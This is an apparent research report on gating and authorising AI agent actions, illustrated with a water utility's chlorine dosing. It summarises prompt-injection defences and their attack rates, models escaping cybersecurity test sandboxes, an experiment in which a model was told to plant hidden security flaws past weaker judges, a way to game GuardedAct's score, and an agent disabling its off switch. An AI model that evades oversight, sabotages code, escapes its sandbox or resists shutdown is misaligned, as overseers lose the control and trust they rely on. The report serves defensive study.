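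Some products sold as controls do not stop anything. In *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, Wang (2026) separates systems that can pause an action before it takes effect from those that only receive a record afterwards, and says every approval should be labelled to show which kind it came from. For example, if an engineer signs off on a dose after a pump has delivered it, the signature is only a record.

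### Permissions wider than they look

Many agents have a tool that runs any command on a computer, and permitting that tool permits nearly everything. Wang points out that sending data to outsiders may be a named tool call in one system and a typed command in another. An agent whose whitelist omits "publish data" but includes "run a command" may therefore still be able to publish data. Inspecting the text of each command is of limited help, because there are many ways to write a command with the same effect. At the plant, the equivalent would be permission to write any value to any control register. The usual remedy is to replace the general tool with narrow ones, such as a command that takes only a plant and a dose. Someone then has to build each narrow tool, and the AI can no longer handle situations nobody foresaw.

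A query that makes changes may be hard to spot if it looks read-only. In most databases, a request to retrieve records can call a stored function that adds or deletes them. Some instruments clear an alarm once a program has read it. Designers often allow reading freely because they assume it changes nothing, so an action wrongly labeled read-only escapes checks in every task. Giving the AI a database account with no permission to write is better than trusting the label. Even that can fail, because many databases let a stored function run with its owner's permissions instead of the caller's.

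This last weakness is called the *confused deputy*, after a story in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, had a compiler, a program that translates users' code for the machine. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging notes. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user wasn't allowed to write to that file, but the compiler was. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it write the notes over the billing records.

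Every check in the story worked as designed. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from both the company and the user and had no way to indicate which it was using. Tymshare first added a command for switching between them, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and the conditions for opening a file had already grown to fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy preferred *capabilities*, unforgeable tokens that identify a file and grant access to it. A user who wanted notes in a file would have to hand over a token for that file, so this user, who had no token for the billing records, could not have directed the compiler to write there.

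A water utility could make the same mistake with a scheduling program that has authority over every pump so that it can run cleaning cycles. If the AI may send requests to the scheduler, and the scheduler acts on them with its own authority, the AI's effective scope is every pump in the city. The AI's own access settings would not show this, so the engineers would have to trace what each program it can send requests to can do on its behalf.

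### What fixed rules prevent, and what they cost

Most measurements for AI agents come from the AgentDojo benchmark, where attack success is the share of runs in which the agent follows a planted instruction. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) have a model write a whitelist of tools and values for each task, and ordinary software blocks any call the list does not cover. The model can propose changes as the agent gets more information. The software applies changes that narrow the list, but changes that widen it need approval. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent, attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the researchers approved every widening automatically to imitate a careless user. On a second benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that on AgentDojo, Progent lowered the share of tasks completed from 79.4% to 76.3% without an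 attack and raised it from 54.0% to 61.3% under attack.

When a person reviewed the whitelists and every expansion of them, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell to zero. A reviewer can do this when the suspicious request is an email to a stranger, but engineers asked to widen the permitted range of chlorine doses would face the same question they could not answer before.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues also published in 2025, restricts the agent's plan. One model receives only the user's request and writes a program that fixes in advance which tools the agent may call and in what order. A second model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material, but cannot call tools. Software tracks where each piece of data came from and can apply access rules to it. Yu and colleagues report from CaMeL's own evaluation that it stopped every attack for some models and lowered the task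 completion rate by 3 to 32 percentage points. In the main configuration, the rate fell from 84% to 77%.

Hardy's problem also arises when agents pass work to one another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The first two agents handled it as untrusted data. The third received it in a message from another agent, treated it as a legitimate instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. To prevent this, the paper proposes sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. The tests ran CaMeL without its access rules, so these figures measure the effect of fixing the plan in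 advance.

Yu and colleagues' own gate uses three or four fixed rules for each area of work. The banking rules, for example, allow payments only to people whom the user has named or already paid. The results, again with a small open model, vary widely between areas:

| Area of work | Attack success, no rules | Attack success, with rules | Tasks completed, no rules | Tasks completed, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
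| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Workplace chat | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The rules refuse targets that the user did not name, so the losses depend mainly on how often a legitimate task involves a person, page or file that the agent discovers by reading. In the chat tasks, most of the work involves such targets. An AI that doses a city's water is closer to the chat agent than to the banking one, because its job is to find the right dose from sensor readings. A rule that allowed only doses somebody had already named would block most of what the city bought it to do.

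Rules that a model writes for each request have the opposite problem, because the request may leave out details the rules need. When Yu and colleagues ran Progent on the same banking tasks, attack success fell to 5.6%. Twelve of the 16 attacks that succeeded involved two requests to pay a bill. Neither request named the account to pay, so a list derived from it could not specify the payee.

Other work suggests that stopping the last few attacks can greatly reduce how many tasks an agent completes. In *SPA* (2026), an agent that planned its actions in advance suffered 4 successful attacks in 949 runs. Rules on where data could flow stopped all four but cut completed tasks from 53% to 29%. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a whitelist of known payees that lowered completion on ordinary banking tasks from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a legitimate payment to someone new. Without the whitelist, neither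 of the 2026 models in that test fell for any attack, though each condition had only 20 cases. Before any protection was added, the strongest models in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests also seldom fell for the planted instructions (0.0% for GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Claude Fable 5).

AgentDojo is a weak test of whether good models still need the rules, because its attacks are fixed and real attackers adjust theirs. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) let the attacks adapt to five defences that had nearly stopped the fixed ones on one agent, and only Progent still held. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a harsher trial, in which the researchers inserted the attacker's command directly, as if the model were wholly under hostile control. Eighteen attacks in 609 cases succeeded, four of them because the policy lacked a rule it needed. This trial is the closest of these experiments to the report's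 question because the model's own judgment could not affect the result.

AgentDojo may also make the rules look more useful than they are. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, and CaMeL and Progent lost much of their usefulness on them. The loss may be smaller with stronger models. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models.

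### How well boundaries held in 2026

These experiments assume that the boundary is where its designers think it is. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models had crossed the intended limits of a cybersecurity test and reached outside systems. According to *Agentic AI needs an undo button*, an opinion article in The Business Times, the Anthropic and Meta test environments had unintended Internet access. OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face.

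Anthropic and Meta planned to limit access, but their equipment did not enforce the limit. OpenAI had a real barrier, but it contained a flaw. An authorizer relying on a description of the test environment would have approved all three. Scope can be checked only by inspecting the actual connections and permissions, and inspecting them again after each change. Even then, the check can fail because of an undiscovered flaw.

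### Harm inside the list

Suppose the boundary does hold. Let $W$ be the set of actions on the whitelist and $h(a)$ the harm that action $a$ would do, with any knock-on effects included. For every action $a$ that gets through,

$$h(a)\le \max_{w\in W} h(w).$$

No single action can do more harm than the worst one on the list. The gate guarantees that $a$ is in $W$, but someone still has to estimate $h$, and the inequality doesn't show which permitted action the AI will choose.

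In Yu and colleagues' banking tests, the gate blocked every payment to the attacker's account, and the benchmark recorded no successful attacks. But in 8 of 288 runs, the agent responded to the planted instruction by paying somebody else, and the gate allowed it because the recipient was already in the user's payment history. With a second model this happened in 11 of 140 runs, for a total of $41,250. Most of that was four payments of $10,000 in a task where the user had only asked a question.

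The city can make the worst case less harmful by shortening the list. With a maximum of 3.0 milligrams at one plant, the AI cannot set 26 or change anything in the rest of the network. With a maximum of 2.0, it could not make this proposal, and if the forecast is right, the far end of the network would run out of chlorine by the weekend. Any list that lets the AI set 2.6 milligrams lets it do so whether or not the river water needs that much.

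## Blast radius and measures of side effects

A whitelist limits harm to that of the worst permitted action, but someone still has to work out how bad that action could be. Engineers usually start with its blast radius. They either determine what the action can reach, which gives an upper limit, or estimate what it will affect.

### What an action can reach

When engineers build the system, they can set an upper limit on the damage an agent can do. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a series of containers around an agent: an isolated process, then a restricted set of files, then limits on network access, and finally caps on requests and spending. If the containers hold, the damage stays inside them whatever the agent proposes. Because a sandbox limits the damage, Codex CLI, a coding agent, can offer a mode that runs without asking for approval. Tighter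 containers also leave an agent less able to do its job.

The water utility could do something similar with hardware. The chlorine pump can affect only the districts this plant supplies, and a pump too small to deliver more than 3 milligrams per litre at normal flow would keep the dose within that limit even if all the software failed.

However, reach is a crude measure. One pump setting affects everybody downstream, so raising the dose by 0.1 milligrams has the same reach as raising it by 0.6. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) has the same limitation. It calculates the blast radius of a pair of actions from the distance between them in a company's tree of resources, weighted by how sensitive those resources are. Two actions on the same resource get a radius of zero, even if one reads a file and the other deletes it. The paper therefore calls the result a measure of structural span,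 not severity.

### Who supplies the estimate

Somebody has to estimate a change's effects to tell whether it is small or large, and the AI that proposed the change may have the best model for doing so. In *How should coding agents enforce approval boundaries*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one commenter distrusts sorting actions by expected blast radius because the radius is "a prediction made by the same system you're gating". The commenter would block actions by type and then by target, both of which a gate can observe. Narrow credentials and sandboxes would set the radius in advance, so the gate would never have to calculate it.

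Naiff and Goel (2023) object in *Low-impact agency* that an agent told to keep its impact low calculates that impact with its own model of the world, so it has an incentive to distort the model until a harmful action counts as harmless. Even an honest agent could go wrong, because its idea of a large impact may drift away from people's as it learns more about the world.

But the objection applies only if the estimate comes from the system under review. The utility could use EPANET, a water-network simulator from the EPA, the US environmental regulator. EPANET calculates how a substance spreads and decays in the pipes, how old the water is at each point, and what share of the flow from one point reaches each of the others. The engineers could enter a dose of 2.6 milligrams and see the predicted chlorine level in each district without relying on the AI's forecast.

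They would still need to know how fast chlorine will decay in next week's warmer water. If they take that figure from the AI, the check becomes circular again because it relies on the AI's own estimate. A simulator also leaves out anything nobody has entered, such as a kidney clinic that must filter all the chlorine out of its water before dialysis.

### GuardedAct

Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, built an independent estimate into a gate called GuardedAct, which supervises an AI that repairs online services. When something breaks, a language model proposes several repairs from a whitelist of five types, such as restarting a service or returning a configuration to an earlier version. GuardedAct tries each repair on a simulated copy of the system and calculates a blast radius:

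$$B(a)=\sum_{s\in N(a)} w(s)\,p(s\mid a).$$

Here $N(a)$ is the set of services within three steps of the target on a map of service dependencies. The weight $w(s)$ is how much traffic service $s$ carries, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $p(s\mid a)$ is the fraction of a simulated minute during which $s$ becomes much slower or produces many more errors.

The gate then combines the radius with reversibility in a score that Cai and colleagues call rollback confidence:

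$$RC(a)=1-\frac{B(a)}{B_{\max}}\,\bigl(1-r(a)\bigr).$$

$B_{\max}$ is the largest radius among the repairs being considered, and $r$ is a rating from 0 to 1 of how easily people can undo a repair of that type. Cai and colleagues set the ratings from 30 past recoveries they had labelled by hand. Returning a configuration to an earlier version gets 0.90 and a restart gets 0.10. By default, a repair that scores at least 0.6 goes ahead automatically and a person reviews the rest.

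| Repair | $B/B_{\max}$ | $r$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration change with the largest radius | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Restart with a small radius | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| The same restart, if it is the only candidate | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The top two repairs score almost the same, though one causes widespread disruption that is easy to undo and the other causes minor disruption that is nearly permanent. An operator might reasonably accept one and refuse the other, but the score does not distinguish them. The score also can't fall below $r$, so a configuration change always passes the default threshold, however many services it disrupts.

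Dividing by the largest candidate's radius means the score doesn't reflect the absolute size of the damage. Suppose a restart has a radius of 0.5. Proposed alone, it scores 0.10 and goes to a person. If the model also proposes a repair with a radius of 5, the same restart scores 0.91 and goes ahead. The model could therefore get a repair past the gate by also listing a much worse one, even though it has no control over the simulator. Dividing by a fixed number, such as the radius of a total outage, would prevent this.

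Cai and colleagues tested the gate on a demonstration social network with 30 running components. They introduced five kinds of fault, such as a memory leak and an invalid setting, and ran 100 trials of each. They define "collateral damage" as the share of previously unaffected services that got worse after the repair.

| Method | Recovered within five minutes | Collateral damage | Actions sent to a person |
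|---|---|---|---|
| Model acts directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 0% |
| Fixed rules for each fault | 66.0% | 19.8% | 0% |
| Model limited to five types of repair | 78.0% | 14.2% | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 35.0% |

Limiting the model to five types of repair accounts for more than half of the reduction in collateral damage. The simulation and the score account for the rest and add about eight seconds per repair. When a repair failed and the system tried to undo it, the undo succeeded 90% of the time with GuardedAct and 55% of the time when the model acted directly.

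The results come from one application, and the method assumes that the dependency map is complete. If the initial diagnosis identifies the wrong service, a useless repair can look harmless in simulation and go ahead. GuardedAct also relies on people for the difficult cases. When Cai and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9, the harm rate fell from 12% to below 2%, but the share of actions sent to a person rose from 5% to 80%. Raising the threshold makes sense only if that person can judge the repair.

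### Side effects without a list

GuardedAct's designers had to decide in advance what counts as damage. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a more general definition, which covers any action that changes something without the user's authorization, such as contacting the wrong person. Eleven leading models took such actions in 15.2% of 2,211 runs on email, calendar and support-ticket tasks, and in 38.8% of the runs where the request was ambiguous. The rate varied almost fivefold among models that completed similar numbers of tasks. Asking the user would resolve many ambiguous requests, but it may be hard to train models to ask. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), no version of the trained agent learned to ask when a contact's name was ambiguous.

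Authorization works as a test if the user knows what they asked for. It is less useful at the plant, because the engineers' signatures would authorize the dose and, in effect, all its consequences, including by-products.

An older line of research tries to measure side effects without a list of forbidden ones. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise a numerical reward. The designer subtracts a penalty for how far the agent's action takes the world from a baseline, the state the world would otherwise be in. If a robot has to cross a room quickly and nobody mentioned the vase in the way, the penalty should make it go around the vase.

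Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, base the penalty on which states the agent can still get to. Let $R(x;y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. In its simplest form, it is 1 if the agent can get from $x$ to $y$ and 0 if it cannot. For a current state $s$ and a baseline $s'$, *relative reachability* is the average loss over all states:

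$$d_{RR}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\max\bigl(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\bigr).$$

*Attainable utility preservation*, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, uses goals instead of states. The designer picks some auxiliary goals, which can be random. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the best total the agent could still achieve on goal $i$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing. The penalty is

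$$\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose a room contains two vases that a robot can break but not mend. The room has four states: both vases intact, only the left intact, only the right intact, or both broken. Take three auxiliary goals: an intact left vase, an intact right vase, and two broken vases. Each goal is worth 1 if the robot can still achieve it. The table also includes a simpler measure, based only on whether the robot can return to the baseline.

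| Action | Reachable states | Cannot return to baseline | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Break one vase | 2 of 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Break both | 1 of 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Under the simple measure, a robot that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking the other. The two newer measures penalise it for the second vase too. They do this without any rule about vases, even though one of the auxiliary goals is to break everything. With a weight of 0.67, the penalty for breaking one vase is about 0.22, so the robot will walk around the vase unless the shortcut is worth more than that.

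Turner and colleagues tested agents on five small grid worlds, each designed to elicit a particular side effect. An agent with their full method avoided all five. In a separate test, five random auxiliary goals were enough. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, later found that one random goal could prevent many side effects in larger simulated worlds, probably because breaking things tends to interfere with most goals, including ones nobody has thought of. This is promising for an authorizer who can't say what matters, but the experiments used small artificial worlds with few kinds of damage.

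The attainable utility penalty also counts increases in what the agent can do. In one of the five worlds, somebody is about to switch the agent off, and the agent can disable the switch. Agents penalized only for losses disabled it, because staying on would help them with nearly every goal. However, penalizing increases also discourages improvements. Naiff and Goel describe how an agent can avoid the penalty by getting something else to do the work, since the measure covers only the agent's own abilities. At the plant, the agent could use the scheduling program, which has authority over every pump.

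### Choosing the baseline

Both measures depend heavily on the baseline. One possible baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a toy sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore it. An agent with either penalty therefore took the dish off the belt, though its task had nothing to do with sushi. The researchers call this *interference*. An agent with no penalty left the sushi alone most of the time.

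Another possible baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to intervene. But suppose the agent's task is to save a vase from falling off the end of the belt. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so an intact vase counts as a side effect. With several versions of the penalty, the agent saved the vase, collected its reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which is called *offsetting*.

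Turner and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. Their method penalizes the agent for a change once, when the agent makes it, and the agent gains nothing by reversing it later. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase falling off a conveyor belt some time after the agent puts it there, the method has to simulate what follows from acting and from doing nothing. This again requires a reliable $T$, the model of what each action leads to.

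In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out that some offsetting is good. A robot that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again before the wind knocks something over. With a step-by-step baseline, the robot is penalized for opening the door and gets no credit for closing it. They conclude that no existing baseline allows the good kind of offsetting while preventing the bad kind.

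A third failure occurs when doing nothing is dangerous. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so a measure that uses doing nothing as its baseline doesn't count coffee spilled by the agent's driving as a side effect. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using "follow the road" as the baseline instead, but somebody has to define the equivalent for each task. Lindner and colleagues consider this an open problem for any system that has to keep controlling something, which would include one running a chlorine pump.

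### The chlorine dose

All three failures can occur at the plant. If the baseline is Monday's water, the AI has a reason to counteract the warming river, which is interference, although here the city may want it. If the baseline is a world in which the AI never changed the dose, and its forecast is right, clean water at the far end of the network counts as a deviation, so the AI has a reason to let the chlorine run out once it has collected its reward. If "doing nothing" means sending the pump no commands, and the pump stops without them, almost any dose looks good by comparison. The sensible baseline is probably to keep dosing at 2.0 milligrams, but choosing it requires a decision about how to run a water system that the mathematics can't settle.

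The result also depends on how the engineers describe the state of the world. If a state is just a pump setting, the utility can always go from 2.6 back to 2.0, so relative reachability gives a penalty of zero and leaves out everything the engineers are worried about. If a state also includes what residents have drunk, the utility can't undo the change, and the penalty is positive. But the penalty would be positive for a change to 2.01 as well, because nearly every action is irreversible under this description.

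Somebody therefore has to choose which features count. Naiff and Goel give an extreme example in which an AI works out that its actions will slightly shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact were measured by the mass moved, killing everybody on Earth would be trivial in comparison. The engineers at the plant could choose the levels of chlorine in each district, by-products, and lead at a sample of taps. This choice is a judgement about what people value, but the utility can make it beforehand, as with the maximum dose.

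The chosen features still need weights. GuardedAct's formula weights each service by its traffic, and the equivalent here would be each district's share of the water. Suppose a simulation shows that at 2.6 milligrams, water in the nearest district, which uses 30% of the supply, would taste unpleasant all week. That contributes $0.3\times 1=0.30$. At 2.0 milligrams, water in the farthest district, which uses 10%, would have too little chlorine for half the week, which contributes $0.1\times 0.5=0.05$. By this measure the higher dose is six times worse, even though it causes a bad taste while the lower dose could lead to infection.

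Lindner and colleagues make a similar point with an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of its waste. The AI may choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Changing the weight of the penalty doesn't help, because a high weight keeps the plant shut and a low one may let it release poison. A measure of impact helps engineers decide how much scrutiny a proposal needs by showing how much will change, but they also have to know whether the change is bad.

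### A penalty that adjusts itself

Choosing the penalty's weight is also hard. The useful range can be very narrow, and designers who lower the weight step by step may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) present Calibrated Collective Oversight, a method that chooses among an agent's proposals with the help of several weaker judges and automatically adjusts the weight in response to results.

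The agent rates each proposed action $a$ with a utility $U(a)$. Each judge $i$ then gives the action a score $q_i(a)$. One candidate is always a cautious baseline action $a_0$, and the penalty is the total distance between the judges' scores for $a$ and their scores for $a_0$:

$$\Delta(a)=\sum_i |q_i(a)-q_i(a_0)|.$$

The system takes the action with the highest $U(a)-\lambda\Delta(a)$. It then observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

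$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha).$$

The target $\alpha$ is the average loss the user will accept, and $\eta$ sets the size of the steps. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\eta=0.3$, a bad outcome raises $\lambda$ by 0.285 and a good one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 good outcomes to cancel one bad one, which is a rate of one bad outcome in twenty.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss up to step $t$ is at most

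$$\alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{t+1},$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting weight and $\bar\lambda$ is a weight high enough to make the system always choose the baseline. The reason is fairly simple. Losses above the target push $\lambda$ up, but once it passes $\bar\lambda$ the system takes only the baseline action, which by assumption causes no loss. The excess losses therefore have a fixed total, and their average shrinks with time. The proof works even if an adversary chooses the situations.

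The guarantee can take a while to become useful. If $\bar\lambda$ is 3, $\lambda_0$ is 0 and $\eta$ is 0.3, the bound is still 3.7 percentage points above the target after 300 decisions, which take nearly six years at one dose change a week.

In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For about half of the issues, Overman and Bayati secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the patch it worked on longest. The baseline was the patch it worked on least, which never contained a planted flaw. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged each patch after seeing it with four random files from the project.

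| Target | Chosen patches with a planted flaw | Issues solved | Issues solved by random choice with as many flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The share of flawed patches stayed close to the target or below it. The last column, calculated from the top and bottom rows, shows how many issues a system would solve if it ignored the judges and chose at random between the patch that was worked on longest and the baseline, in the proportion that gave the same share of flaws. The judges improved on this by about one percentage point at most. At the 5% target, the system solved roughly 7 more issues than the baseline alone and let through 15 planted flaws. So the judges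 probably could not detect the flaws very well, and most of the control came from finding out afterwards which patches were flawed. A separate test with OpenAI's models supports this, since even a single judge kept the rate at 7.1% for a 5% target.

The method did adapt well to a sudden change. When Overman and Bayati raised the share of sabotaged issues from 20% to 80%, it kept flawed patches at 6.1% against a target of 5%, while a majority vote with an adjustable threshold let through 18.2%.

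The trade-off was better on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that test whether an agent behaves ethically. In one game, the agent's rate of avoidable violations fell from 21.5% without the penalty to 12.7% with a target of 15%, and its reward stayed about the same. In another, a 10% target reduced violations from 30.0% to 8.2% and reward from 435 to 332. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the games and, in separate calls, counted the violations, so the violation rates are a model's judgements.

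The guarantee requires someone to observe the loss after each action. Overman and Bayati show that it survives random errors in the observations and delays of limited length. The utility can measure chlorine at the taps within days, but illness from by-products might take decades to appear. If the observations are consistently wrong in one direction, the error in the guarantee never goes away. Overman and Bayati also say that the method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes, because it controls an average. A 5% target may be acceptable for complaints about taste, but not for poisoning.

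The baseline must also be safe. Suppose the system treats 2.0 milligrams as the baseline and the AI's forecast is right. People at the far end of the network fall ill, and the system records a loss. It then raises $\lambda$, which holds the dose more firmly at 2.0 milligrams, and more people fall ill.

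## When an action counts as reversible

An authorizer who cannot estimate how much harm an action would do may still be able to establish that somebody could undo it. "Undo" can mean *restoration* or *compensation*, but only an action that allows restoration counts as reversible. Restoration brings back the prior state in full, as opening a saved copy does for a document. Compensation makes up for an effect but leaves some residue. A refund for a wrong charge, for example, returns the money but not the week the customer spent without it. An action is *irreversible* if neither is possible, as when an agent publishes a password, because nothing can make its readers forget it.

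*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) separates ordinary database changes, which a system can undo if a job fails halfway, from "real" actions such as dispensing cash, which it cannot undo. Once a job is complete, the only way to alter its effects is to run another one. If a company has underpaid someone, for example, it makes a further payment.

### What exact restoration requires

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, define reversibility algebraically. An action $a$ is reversible if there is a second action $a^{-1}$ such that

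$$\text{exec}(a^{-1})\circ\text{exec}(a)\equiv\text{id}.$$

An action $a$ is reversible if carrying out $a$ and then its inverse $a^{-1}$ leaves the world as it was, whatever its starting state. The paper's examples are creating a file and deleting it, and setting a flag and unsetting it.

The definition is stricter than the examples suggest. If the flag was already set, setting it changes nothing and unsetting it turns it off, so the two steps don't restore the original state. "Set the dose to 2.6" has the same problem. The earlier dose might have been 2.0 or 2.2, and no single fixed command restores the earlier dose in both cases. An inverse exists only if someone has recorded the old value, so that the command can be "set the dose to the recorded value".

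*Can You Undo It?*, by Deepak Waghmare and Shaad Sufi, sets three requirements for exact restoration. The prior state must be recorded in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action. The actor must already be able to restore that state without anyone else's intervention. And no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The algebra covers the last two requirements only indirectly. An action can have an inverse that the actor has no permission to run, and whether an outsider's knowledge matters depends on how broadly one describes the state of the world.

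The record is often the easiest of these to arrange. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends leaving critical tasks, such as database updates, to a fixed script, which can produce an "undo file" that describes the original state.

The requirement about authority has an odd consequence at the plant. If the gate requires two signatures for every change, including a return to 2.0 milligrams, neither the AI nor an engineer alone on a night shift can restore the dose. The utility could avoid this by approving the return in advance, when the engineers sign for 2.6.

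Zhai and colleagues divide actions into four classes: those that leave the world unchanged, those with an exact inverse, those that allow only compensation, and those that allow neither. They use these classes to work out what happens when a user changes the instructions while an agent is working. Abandoning an action that changed nothing takes no work, and abandoning a reversible one takes only running the inverse. If a compensable action conflicts with the new instructions, somebody has to provide the compensation. If an irreversible one does, nobody can satisfy the new instructions in full. This result follows directly from the definitions, but it means that a more capable AI cannot make a settled payment any easier to recall. Only different tools, or leaving the irreversible steps until later, would help.

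They also tested a recovery method that goes back to just before the earliest conflicting action with no exact inverse, undoes or compensates for what followed, and plans again from there. With DeepSeek-V3 and simulated tools, a judge model scored the results 3.07 out of 5 on average. Undoing everything and restarting scored 3.17, a difference that could have been due to chance, but it discarded 11.4 completed steps per run, compared with 0.8 for the first method. An agent given the final instructions from the start scored 3.79, so neither kind of recovery fully made up for having started on the wrong task.

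### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi use five classes. The examples below come from their tests of Git, a program that keeps successive versions of files, and SQLite, a small database program.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to recover | Viewing the changes chosen for the next version in Git | Act |
| R1, restorable | All three requirements hold | Saving a new version in Git | Act, then notify |
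| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, reaches a state the actor accepts | Creating a database table | Ask, or use a budget approved beforehand |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clearing the list of changes chosen for the next version | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall it or compensate for it | Running a command that changes database records | Never act alone |

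An action with several effects takes the class of its worst effect. An unclassified tool counts as R4 unless a trusted source has described its effects. R3 includes changes to access rights, service availability and physical equipment. Preparation can improve an action's class. For example, an edit to a private file counts as restorable if the system first saves a copy and confirms that it did. If the copy fails, the edit returns to its original class. The classes describe actions that work as requested, so they don't cover malfunctioning tools.

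Other schemes disagree about messages. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which describes an interface for agents that operate apps, treats a mistaken notification the same way. Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can later delete the message. A correction may be enough if the email gave the wrong time for a meeting, but not if it contained someone's medical records. An authorizer who can't judge the content would be safer with the stricter rule.

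Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, use a score instead of fixed classes. For each area of work, people write down in advance what would undo each tool's actions, and a gate checks that an action can be undone before allowing it. An action with an exact inverse scores up to 1, and one with an irreversible or external effect scores 0. One that can only be compensated for scores $w(1-w_{\text{loss}})$, where $w$ is how confident the entry's writers were, and $w_{\text{loss}}$ is how large someone judged the loss, such as a cancellation fee, to be. The gate refuses anything below 0.80, so with full confidence it accepts a loss of 0.2 and refuses a loss of 0.3.

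Kang and colleagues describe the route back as a hypothesis about recovery, not proof that it will work. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, their gate raised the average score in 8 of 18 combinations of model and subject. Four of six models did better on airline tasks with the gate. Stronger models often did worse, and one fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on retail tasks. The scores measure completed tasks, so they are not direct evidence of how much harm the gate prevented.

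### A registry of 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI agents to software. They put 333 tools in R0 because those tools change nothing. They classed the other 203 as restorable (31), compensable (18), hard to recover (39) or irreversible (115). A count of tools is a poor guide to how often agents take irreversible actions. Anthropic has estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible.

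Developers can already label these tools with hints such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi found comparable hints for 481 tools and translated them into classes. The resulting classes differed from the registry's for 118 tools, including all 13 compensable ones, because the hints cannot express compensation. Under the protocol's specification, users should not trust the hints unless they trust whoever wrote them.

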